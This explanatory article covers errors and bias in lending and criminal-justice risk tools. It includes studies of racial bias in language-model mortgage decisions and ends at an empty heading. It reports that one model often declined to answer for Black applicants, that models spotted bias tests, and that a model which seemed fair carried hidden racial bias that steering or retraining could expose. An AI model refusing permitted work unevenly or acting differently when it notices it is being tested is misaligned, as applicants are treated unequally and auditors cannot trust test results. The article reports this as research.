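An applicant with a quality of 60 deserves the loan. She has a 23 per cent chance of being wrongly refused if her file is thick, and a 54 per cent chance if it is thin and the lender allows for the noise. The lender is using its information correctly and has no rule against her or anyone like her. If it ignores the noise, it refuses fewer good applicants but approves more bad ones.

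The example assumes that the average applicant falls below the cut-off. When the average applicant is above it, noisier information can raise the overall approval rate, because the lender relies more on the average when it knows less about each applicant. The lender can still refuse some good applicants.

Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap in accuracy by training separate models for each group, giving minority borrowers more weight in training, and using machine learning on hundreds of credit-report features. None of these changes to the algorithm meaningfully closed it. Differences in the contents of credit files, such as the number of loans and past defaults, explained about half of the gap.

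In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the disparities in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom the lender should have accepted in the first place. These estimates depend on an economic model of how lenders decide, and some lenders now use data, such as rent payments, that credit files often lacked at the time. But the problem tends to persist, because a person who cannot get a loan also cannot build the repayment record that would make the next score more reliable.

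### Whose errors count

Extra data can help a lender assess applicants with little credit history, but the lender's and applicants' interests may conflict over which data to use. A model for solar-panel loans to poor households in rural India became slightly more accurate but less fair when it used applicants' surnames, which often indicate caste or religion in India.

Suppose that among 1,000 such applications, using surnames prevents 15 defaults but leads to 10 more refusals of people who would have repaid. That makes five fewer errors in total, and the lender gains more than it would if all errors were equally costly, because a default costs it far more than a lost customer. But if the 10 people all have surnames from one caste, they lose access to electric light because of how their neighbours repaid. Society has an interest in avoiding the 15 defaults, which might have left families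 in debt, and also in whether a caste that already had less access to credit now has even less.

Leaving out group membership does not guarantee fair treatment either. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Its fully automated system did not use race or gender. If the system had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have earned similar returns, allowing for the higher returns it sought on riskier loans. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent, so women paid too much relative to their risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers got favourable prices.

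The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but US law forbids lenders to use them. The return figures cover only people who received loans, and the platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses. Still, a lender whose model overestimates women's risk enough to overcharge them has probably also refused some women whose estimated risk was just over the limit for approval.

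### Language models as underwriters

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and can answer a written question about a loan without training on repayment records. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested such models on mortgage decisions because the rules are strict, the data are public, and banks are adopting the same models for other work. They don't expect lenders to hand mortgage decisions to an off-the-shelf chatbot.

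The researchers started with 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They wrote six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The income, loan amount, property value and other details stayed the same. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer.

GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical white ones, and suggested interest rates that were 0.35 points higher on average. At credit scores of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points. For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that observable risk factors explained most of the difference in refusals between minority and white applicants at real lenders.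 The remaining gap was 1 to 2 points, and risk factors missing from the data accounted for at least some of it.

Bowen and colleagues equate the 8.5-point gap with a drop of 120 points in a white applicant's credit score. This conversion is shaky because it uses the average effect of credit scores across both groups, but credit scores had much less effect on GPT-4 Turbo's responses for white applicants. Their estimate for white applicants implies a drop of about 270 points, far beyond the 150-point range they tested. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the average equivalent drop was 52 points. Results varied widely between models. Claude 3 Opus had a gap of 9.8 points and often declined to answer when the applicant was Black, while the larger Llama 3 model approved almost everyone and showed no significant gap in approvals.

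Adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the rate gap.

Lenders may not use race in their decisions, so the results for indirect signals of race are closer to what happens in practice. When only the applicant's name suggested race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points. Changing the applicant's city from the one with the state's smallest Black population to the one with its largest did not significantly change approvals, but it raised interest rates slightly.

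It is unclear whether the lower approval rates were a reasonable response to risk. In conference slides on the same project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 real loans and found no significant racial difference in late payments, but the raw figures are compatible with a late-payment rate for Black borrowers from 7 points lower to 9 points higher. The evidence of unequal treatment is much stronger, because the applications in the main experiment were identical apart from race and credit score.

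#### Results on newer models

Later experiments changed the design as well as the models, so they cannot show directly whether the original gap has closed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest new gaps. The researchers gave four small open models 8,373 mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Each model received every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's details and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York state, but 34.0 per cent of the same applications when they appeared to come from mostly white ones. Its gap averaged 12 percentage points across all states and groups, while Mistral-7B's was under 1 point.

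The prompts gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is a much more direct signal than a name. They contained no credit score, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Real lenders had refused every application in the sample, so the models were not necessarily right to approve one. The experiment therefore shows that the models treated applicants inconsistently, but not how many they wrongly refused.

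Instructions against bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood characteristics cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A general instruction to be fair and comply with the law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues did not use the prompt format the models were trained on, which could have weakened the instructions.

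Mistral-7B had near-equal refusal rates across groups but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic New York neighbourhood, it cited "Other" for 51.3 per cent of the Hispanic versions and 7.7 per cent of the white ones. A version of Llama adapted for finance more often cited credit history when refusing applicants from some minority neighbourhoods, though the prompt included no information about credit history, and an applicant can't do much with either reason.

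Much larger and newer models gave a different result in September 2026. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on lending, hiring and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of being listed first in a ranking was about as large as any group's gain or loss from its names.

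These results are encouraging, but they don't clearly reverse the earlier findings. The lending test used only 12 invented credit files, and names had produced a small gap even in GPT-4 Turbo. The side-by-side ranking of lending applicants was also too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one found in earlier work on charitable aid. When asked, the models nearly always recognised an obvious bias test, so the main ranking test disguised its purpose by also varying the quality of the applications.

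Current models can still go wrong on narrower tasks. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage paperwork, asked seven models which deposits in an applicant's bank records could be of foreign origin. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged deposits from people with Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin Chinese names in all 120 cases. Across all seven models, deposits from people with English names were flagged in 15.7 per cent of cases. The question invited speculation, since any deposit "could" come from abroad. But if a lender demands extra documents for each flagged deposit, some applicants will face delays because of the names of people who sent them money, and a comparison of final approval rates might miss those delays.

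#### Does telling a model to be fair remove the bias?

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found racial gaps in several open models from 2024. They argue that instructing a model to be fair may mask the bias without removing it. Instead, they altered the models' internal calculations to counteract the effect of race, which reduced the gaps by a third on average.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for hidden bias in a model that seemed fair. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.27 per cent of 1,500 invented mortgage applications with typically white names and 27.13 per cent of identical ones with typically Black names, but the two sets produced different patterns of activity inside the model. The researchers calculated the average difference between the patterns, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the model's middle layers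 while it processed 32 approved applications with white names. At the highest strength, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Making the opposite adjustment for refused applications with Black names changed very few decisions.

Differences between names associated with the same race had far less effect, so the model seems to have encoded something related to race. The equal approval rates suggest that it mostly doesn't use this information in ordinary operation, but later changes could still bring out the bias. Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately produced a racial gap by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters. A lender that adapts a model to its own data would therefore need to test it again, even if the original passed.

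### How US law reaches a wrong refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, citing the lender's internal standards isn't enough under the regulation, and an unexplained "Other" comes close to doing that. Accurate reasons let applicants spot a mistake in their file or learn what to improve. They help less with the kind of noise that Blattner and Nelson measured, because "Insufficient credit history" may be an accurate reason for refusing someone who would have repaid.

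Discrimination claims take two forms. Disparate treatment means deliberately basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In disparate impact cases, according to Coots and colleagues, the applicant must identify a specific practice and show a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the only one courts have accepted is assessing creditworthiness. Even then, the applicant can argue that another method would serve that purpose as well with less disparity. A variable like the surname in the Indian model, which slightly improves accuracy but clearly reduces fairness, would be difficult to defend under this test.

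The Cohort Default Rate is harder to judge because it could plausibly predict default. Earnest might have argued in court that it needed the rate to assess applicants with little credit history. Because the company settled, nobody had to establish how much the rate improved its predictions.

In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation because, in its view, the ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau narrowed the regulation in 2026, and opponents have sued to overturn the change.

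Supporters of that view note that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and doesn't mention effects. They contrast it with the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015, partly because its wording refers to the consequences of an action. Supporters also worry that lenders who fear being sued over their statistics will adjust decisions by race, which would itself be disparate treatment. The findings of Coots and colleagues partly support this worry, since the most direct way to correct the platform's errors was to add race and gender to the model.

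Opponents reply that Regulation B had recognised disparate impact for decades, and that congressional committees endorsed the idea when Congress expanded the ECOA in 1976. They also argue that a scoring model has no intentions, and that its designers may not know it disadvantages anyone. If only deliberate discrimination is illegal, a woman who pays too much because a model overestimates her risk has little basis for a federal claim, and the lender has less reason to look for the error.

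The historical record supports both readings of the statute, and the courts will have to choose between them. The opponents have the better argument about incentives. According to the Massachusetts allegations, Earnest did not test its models even when disparate impact was an established basis for liability, and weaker liability is unlikely to make lenders test more. Besides revealing bias, tests for disparate impact can help a lender discover that a variable is making it turn away good customers.

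The narrower regulation leaves some protections in place. Disparate treatment remains illegal, so a lender could not legally enter an applicant's race into the prompt, as Bowen and colleagues did in their experiment. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, because the ECOA itself requires it. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did under its consumer protection act. But several of the state's claims against Earnest relied on alleged ECOA violations, and a similar case would be harder to bring if courts accept the bureau's reading.

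### The EU's classification by use

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classifies systems largely by use, so a language model that scores borrowers can be subject to stricter rules than the same model drafting letters. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before they go on the market, whether or not anyone has complained.

| Sector | High-risk uses | Main limits and exceptions |
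|---|---|---|
| Credit | Assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Excludes systems for detecting financial fraud |
| Criminal justice | Assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement authorities | The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Robots and vehicles | Safety components of regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | For cars, the requirements come through separate vehicle-approval law |

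The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and criminal risk assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

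## Louisiana's TIGER: a rehabilitation score used to bar parole

The EU's categories depend on what a system is for, and a government can change that long after the system is built. For example, Louisiana's prison service adopted a risk assessment tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to work out which prisoners needed help before release, and the parole board took the scores into account. Since August 2024, state law has barred parole for any prisoner TIGER rates as moderate or high risk. The law did not change the tool, so there is no particular reason to think it makes more errors than before, but overestimating a prisoner's risk now does much more harm.

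### Who built TIGER, and why

Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who taught there, developed TIGER with the state corrections department, using a $1.75 million federal grant. A grant record from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency, describes a tool for planning prisoners' return to society, as part of a program for people at medium to high risk of reoffending. Louisiana now uses the tool to deny parole hearings to roughly the same group.

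According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), TIGER's developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. TIGER replaced a 13-question form that was 62 per cent accurate, and was itself "at least 80%" accurate. LSU did not say how it measured accuracy, or how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses. About 42 per cent of parolees were returning to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 58 per cent of the time.

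ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News investigated TIGER in April 2025. Nordyke told ProPublica that the aim was to give the highest-risk prisoners a lot of counselling, therapy and job training. But TIGER scores had also guided parole decisions since 2018, and LSU was proud of that. Shihadeh complained that the old form rated nearly everyone as medium risk, so almost no one got out, whereas TIGER put most prisoners towards the low end. LSU law students used good scores to argue for their clients' release. The developers evidently expected TIGER to influence parole, mainly by helping people get it, but they seem not to have planned for a law that made a bad score final.

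### What a prisoner can change

ProPublica and Verite News named five of the inputs and reported that the score leaves out anything prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves.

| Factor | Counts towards the score | Can a prisoner change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offences committed | Yes | No |
| Age at first arrest | Yes | No |
| Marijuana convictions | Yes | No |
| Past parole revocations | Yes | No |
| Work history | Yes | Not the years before prison |
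| Rehabilitation in prison | No | Yes |

Official descriptions differ slightly. The state's administrative code, as reproduced by Justia, refers to "static and dynamic factors" that identify both a person's risk and the programmes he needs. The dynamic factors, which can change, may serve mostly to identify programmes. The ACLU's *TIGER Algorithmic Audit* used public records to list several risk models, including a "Dynamic Risk Model", but its repository contains no results. Part of the score may therefore change over time.

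In 2021, LSU was developing new versions of TIGER with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Each x is an input, such as the number of past revocations, and each b is a weight fitted to the records. If no x stands for drug treatment, completing treatment does not change p. This matters little when staff use p to decide who should get treatment, because they need to know the risk beforehand, but a parole board needs to know the risk after treatment.

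### The 2024 law

Under the old rules, parole normally required a unanimous vote from a three-member panel. Two votes were enough if the prisoner met certain conditions, including a low-risk rating, a year without a major disciplinary offence and no conviction for a sex offence. A prisoner with a worse rating could still get parole if all three members voted for it.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made the low-risk rating and a unanimous vote compulsory for every grant of parole. Prisoners also need three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release classes where available, any relevant drug treatment, and a literacy, education or job-skills qualification. Most people convicted of violent or sex offences must wait five years after a refusal for another hearing.

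The board can no longer decide that a score is wrong. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024) still lists eight kinds of evidence for panels to weigh, with the risk assessment last, and says there is no "parole release formula". But panels never weigh that evidence for prisoners with moderate or high scores, because the state has cancelled their hearings. The bill made a low score a condition for granting parole but had no provision for cancelling hearings. The state presumably cancelled them because the panel could only deny parole.

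A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024. The TIGER condition therefore applies to people already in prison, who were sentenced when parole was easier to get.

### Two men with the same score

About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, had moderate or high ratings in April 2025, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores.

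Calvin Alexander, who was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, and his daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible for parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Decades earlier he had broken the terms of his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past violations weigh heavily in the score. Alexander said officials had told him he could do nothing to change his score. His family feared he would die before serving the five years left on his sentence.

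Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. His warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction. When a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, Allen said it was. The panel voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was sober, driving a truck and keeping to his parole conditions. The hearing let the board consider his efforts to overcome addiction, which the score could not take into account. His success doesn't show that the tool was badly calibrated, since many people with a moderate risk will do well.

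The corrections department did not answer questions about TIGER. Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, had told a Senate committee that too many unrealistic applications were delaying the most deserving prisoners. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said the governor's reforms would improve public safety.

### Since the investigation

In January 2026 ProPublica and Verite News reported that the board had paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, said the legislation was only one cause. Reforms in 2017 had created a temporary surge of eligible prisoners, and by 2024 a higher proportion of those left had committed violent or sex offences.

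Abbott has a point. According to the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026), hearings had already fallen from 1,682 in 2019 to 763 in 2023, and then fell to 340 in 2024, when the TIGER rule applied for only five months. The share granted also fell, from 50 to 20 per cent. Screening out the riskier candidates should have raised that share, so the drop probably has more to do with the unanimous vote and with Landry's appointees, who hold five of the seven seats.

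The legislature amended the parole statute twice in 2025, but the current text, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, still includes the low-risk condition. Several legal scholars think the condition may be unconstitutional, because the US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment retroactively. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. The state could reply that parole was always discretionary, but that argument is weaker for someone like Alexander, who had a hearing date and lost it.

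### The same error at a higher price

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 prisoners are approaching their parole dates, and 400 of them would return to prison if released. A tool with 80 per cent accuracy makes 200 errors, assumed here to be 100 misses and 100 false alarms. A programme place costs $2,000, and a prisoner who loses parole serves three more years. The board would parole half of the wrongly flagged prisoners if it could hear their cases.

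| What a moderate or high score triggers | Effect on the 100 people wrongly flagged | Who can correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| A programme place | 100 unneeded places, costing $200,000 | Prison staff, by reassigning the place |
| A warning to the board | 50 paroled; 50 kept in, for 150 years in total | The board, at the hearing |
| No hearing | 100 kept in, for 300 years in total | Nobody on the board |

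Using the score as a bar to parole instead of a warning adds 150 years of imprisonment with no additional prediction errors. ProPublica and Verite News put the cost of a prisoner at about $37,000 a year, compared with $2,200 for parole supervision, so those years would cost the state a net $5.2 million, not counting the value of the prisoners' time.

The bar also has a benefit. If the board would have paroled 90 of the 300 people whom the tool flagged correctly, the bar prevents or postpones 90 returns to prison. It doesn't affect the 100 people the tool missed, because they have low scores and still get their hearings.

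Whether 90 returns justify holding 50 people needlessly depends partly on what counts as a return. The corrections department includes returns for technical violations, such as a missed curfew or a failed drug test. In 2024 these accounted for 15 of 73 revocations of parole that the board had granted. Most of the rest involved new criminal activity, so the problem is limited. But if TIGER's training data used the same definition, the score that now bars people from parole partly predicts technical violations.

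The change of use should also have changed the decision threshold. If correct predictions do no harm and leaving out someone who needs a programme is nine times as bad as wasting a place, Elkan's rule gives a threshold of 1/10, so a prisoner with a 30 per cent risk should get the place. If wrongly keeping someone in prison is as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the threshold rises to 1/2, and the same prisoner should not lose parole. The 2024 law requires a "low-risk" designation from an instrument that the corrections secretary approves, but it sets no numerical cut-off, so what counts as "low" depends on the instrument.

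### Would a mandatory rule be fairer?

Parole boards can be arbitrary, as Louisiana's voting figures suggest. Two of Landry's appointees voted for parole in about 21 per cent of their cases, while Ranatza did so nearly twice as often. Officials assign members to cases at random, so a difference this large probably reflects the members more than the prisoners. Before the law changed, some members refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score, while Tony Marabella, a former judge, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished. A fixed rule would at least treat Alexander and Allen the same way.

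But Louisiana's rule removes only the board's discretion to grant parole, not its discretion to refuse it. Someone with a low score still needs every vote on the panel. If each of three members independently has an 80 per cent chance of voting yes, the prisoner would be released about 90 per cent of the time under a majority rule but only 51 per cent under a unanimous one. Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for armed robbery, lost his bid in July 2025 on one member's vote. To reduce arbitrariness, the law could instead have presumed release for people with low scores unless the board gave good reasons against it.

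McMath's efficiency argument is also weak. Hearings fell by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023, so the board was hardly facing a growing backlog. It could also have used the scores to hear the strongest cases first. The law instead requires the board to schedule later hearings, where feasible, in the order people apply.

The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says about 23 per cent of those it released returned to custody over five years, compared with nearly twice that rate for others. The chairman credits careful individual reviews. The gap suggests that members could tell safer prisoners from riskier ones, but it does not prove that parole itself reduces offending, because boards choose people who seem safe. Since the follow-up lasted five years, most of these people must have left prison before 2024, while the board could still overrule TIGER. The return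 rate among parolees with moderate scores would be a better test, but the overall figures don't separate them.

The TIGER condition applies only to the parole board's decisions, which accounted for 342 of 13,075 prison releases in 2023. Another 11,323 people left through "good time", early release earned with credits for conduct and courses.

Megan Stevenson, one of the two law professors behind the jail survey, warned that scores based on work history and drug convictions would disadvantage poor and Black prisoners. Applying the same rule to every prisoner would not remove any such disadvantage.

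### Michigan's classification pilot

Michigan planned to start testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026, at selected men's prisons. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reported for Newsweek that the state had developed the system with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit. It predicts violence in prison, using data that staff can analyse continuously instead of at scheduled reviews. Michigan says the system is meant to match security levels to current behaviour and needs, which suggests that good conduct could lower a prisoner's level.

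A false alarm should do less harm here than in Louisiana because it leads to closer supervision and less freedom of movement rather than a lost chance of release. It can still be serious, because prisoners at higher levels have less access to vocational training and higher education, which could later weaken their case for parole.

The state expects predictions of violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate, but its announcement did not explain the calculation. If 10 per cent of the prisoners flagged under the old system went on to be violent, a 30 per cent improvement could raise that to 13 per cent, leaving 87 false alarms in every 100 flags. It could also mean flagging 65 of every 100 prisoners who go on to be violent, if the old system flagged 50, possibly by flagging many more people overall. These two improvements would affect prisoners very differently.

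Michigan also had not said which data the system uses, whether staff can override it, or how it will check for bias, but it intends to study the pilot before deciding on wider use. Louisiana's experience suggests that the study should also address whether anyone may later use the classifications for release decisions, and what new testing that use would first require.

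## PATTERN and COMPAS: wrong inputs, wrong scores and unequal errors

Louisiana's parole bar can only work as intended if staff calculate each TIGER score correctly. The US federal Bureau of Prisons has had trouble doing that with its own risk assessment tool, PATTERN. When it began scoring prisoners in January 2020, the points table contained misprints and the model behind it was based on miscoded data. Staff also added up the scores by hand for a year and a half, and often got a different result from the computer. COMPAS, a commercial tool that several states use, has a secret formula, so a prisoner who finds a wrong answer on his form can't work out how it affected his score. COMPAS is also the subject of the best-known dispute over whether risk scores treat Black people fairly.

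### How PATTERN scores a prisoner

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress gave the Justice Department 210 days to produce a tool for predicting which federal prisoners would reoffend, and a government shutdown took up part of that time. The developers fitted a model to the records of 149,269 people who had left federal prison between 2009 and 2013. They converted the model's weights into whole-number points so that staff could add up a score on paper.

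PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and each sex has one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending. The general scales predict whether someone will be arrested or returned to federal custody within three years, ignoring traffic offences other than drink-driving. The violent scales predict whether someone will be arrested for a violent offence.

The *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), from the Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, is the latest published review and lists the current points. Age and criminal history affect the score most. On the men's general scale, being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal record adds 40. A man can lose at most 20 points through courses, work, schooling and drug treatment, while misconduct and refusing to pay what he owes can add 11. The table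 shows the score for an invented prisoner who needs drug treatment but has not had any, and who gets no points for the items not shown.

| Item | His record | General scale | Violent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 21 | 12 |
| Criminal history | 5 points under the sentencing guidelines | 16 | 6 |
| History of violence | A minor act seven years ago | 3 | 6 |
| Incident reports | One, not serious | 1 | 1 |
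| Time since last report | Four months | 2 | 2 |
| Schooling | High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| Courses completed | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 41 | 25 |
| Category | | Medium (40 to 54) | Medium (25 to 31) |

Completing one course would take 3 points off his general score and 1 off his violent score, which would make him low risk on both. If nobody recorded the course, he would stay at medium.

### What a category is worth

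The Bureau assigns each prisoner the higher of his two risk categories. Prisoners whose offences don't disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved courses and activities. Those rated minimum or low earn another 5 days if their risk doesn't rise over two consecutive assessments. Prisoners can use the credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or to end their prison term early. Prisoners rated medium or high generally can't use their credits unless they lower their rating or a warden makes an exception.

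In a year of courses, the man in the table would earn about 120 days of credit at medium risk but ordinarily couldn't use them. At low risk, he could earn about 180 days and use them.

Unlike Louisiana's TIGER, PATTERN takes account of what people do in prison. Among men released in the 2019 fiscal year, 30.5 per cent had moved to a lower general risk category between their first and last assessments, and 3 per cent to a higher one. Ageing accounted for about a third of the average drop in points. Of the men who moved down, 35.5 per cent reoffended within three years, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who stayed in the same category. That doesn't prove that prison courses reduced reoffending, since men who finish courses may have been less likely to reoffend to begin with.

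### Misprinted points and miscoded data

In autumn 2020, two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, reviewed the data and code behind PATTERN. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes the errors they found, some of which were misprints. The women's violent scale gave up to 20 points for criminal history when the model called for 10. On the men's violent scale, a recent serious infraction counted double. The published cut-off for minimum risk on the men's general scale was wrong.

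Other mistakes were in the data used to train the model. The developers had meant to use a prisoner's age at assessment but used age at release. They also counted prisoners who had only taken part in a course as having completed it, and counted each day of work in a federal prison factory as a separate work programme. Prison staff mostly scored these items as the manual described, so the model's weights were applied to slightly different measures from the ones used to calculate them.

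When the researchers corrected the data and ran the model again, 37 of its 60 weights changed. They applied the new weights to the 130,669 people in federal prison on 28 November 2020, and 14,170 of them, or 10.8 per cent, moved to a different category. For most, the change made little practical difference, but 5,478 people moved between the low and medium categories, which affects early release. Judged by the new weights, the original tool had rated 2,893 of them too high and 2,585 too low.

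WGCU News (2022), a public radio outlet in Florida, reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong categories. That figure is consistent with the review, but the categories were wrong only when judged against provisional corrected weights that the Attorney General had not approved. Under the first text of the review, posted on 20 January 2021, the Bureau was to reassess all 14,170 people. A revised text reduced the number to 1,745, the people whose category had changed because of misprints alone. Everyone else had to wait for a new version of the tool.

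| Version | In use from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | January 2020 | First version that staff used on prisoners |
| 1.2-R | Early 2021 | Corrected the misprints but kept the old weights |
| 1.3 | April 2022 | New weights from corrected data, and new cut-offs on the general scales |

A 2019 draft included age at first arrest, which TIGER uses, but the developers dropped it before the launch because they believed it would widen racial disparities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described version 1.3 in January 2026.

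The Justice Department maintained that no prisoner had lost time credits because of the errors, since the pandemic had stopped most courses. That may well be true, but from March 2020 the Bureau also used PATTERN scores, among other factors, to choose which prisoners could go home during the pandemic. A man wrongly rated medium risk could have been kept in a crowded prison as a result, and the January 2021 review does not estimate how many were.

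### Mistakes by hand, and after the score

Errors in arithmetic and record-keeping probably put more people in the wrong category than the faulty model did. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the Bureau compared the categories staff had recorded with those a computer program produced from prison records. The two differed for more than 20 per cent of people in custody on that same November date, which would be over 26,000 people. Staff had saved only the final category and not the points for each item, so nobody could trace most of the errors. A sample of paper forms suggested that incident reports and course counts caused the most errors, but staff had sometimes made mistakes even on plain facts such as a past sex-offence conviction.

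The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. Automation prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the records, and someone still has to define each item. The National Institute of Justice found one remaining mismatch between the Bureau's definitions and the developers'. The Bureau counts people on the waiting list for a high school equivalency class as enrolled, while the developers had counted them as not taking part. The difference is worth 1 point on the men's general scale and 3 on the women's, enough to move someone near a cut-off across it.

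Even a correct score doesn't help a prisoner until an official acts on it. GAO's *Federal Prisons* found that the Bureau of Prisons had completed initial risk assessments within the required 28 days for only about 75 per cent of 57,902 people. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), an article on a site that covers federal prisons, reports the auditors' finding on 29,934 people who became eligible to use their credits between March and December 2024. The Bureau had not applied all the credits due towards early transfer for 21,190 of them, or 71 per cent. The effect on those people resembled that of a false alarm, though the model did not cause it. In September 2026 the Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up a central office whose duties include overseeing how staff calculate the credits.

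### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

PATTERN's points table is public, so anyone can check a score against it. New York's parole board uses COMPAS, whose developer, Northpointe (now called Equivant), treats the weights as a trade secret.

In 2016 the parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him high risk. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described his case in *Code of Silence*, a 2017 Washington Monthly article. Rodríguez went through his assessment form and found an answer he thought was plainly wrong. An official had answered yes to question 19, which asked whether Rodríguez appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, although he had gone years without an infraction.

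Rodríguez tried to have the answer changed, but to show that it mattered he needed to know how much it had added to his score, and only Northpointe knew that. A federal prisoner with a similar complaint could work it out quickly. If the Bureau wrongly recorded a minor infraction from last month, the mistake would add 4 points to a man's general score. Rodríguez's answer was also harder to challenge because "notable" is a matter of opinion, so an official can defend a doubtful answer to question 19 more easily than a wrong date of birth.

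Rodríguez went back to the board in 2017 with the same score and argued for parole despite it. The board agreed, and he left prison that May. Question 19 may have barely affected his score, or the board might have refused him in 2016 anyway, but neither he nor the board could find out without the formula.

### Whose risk PATTERN gets wrong

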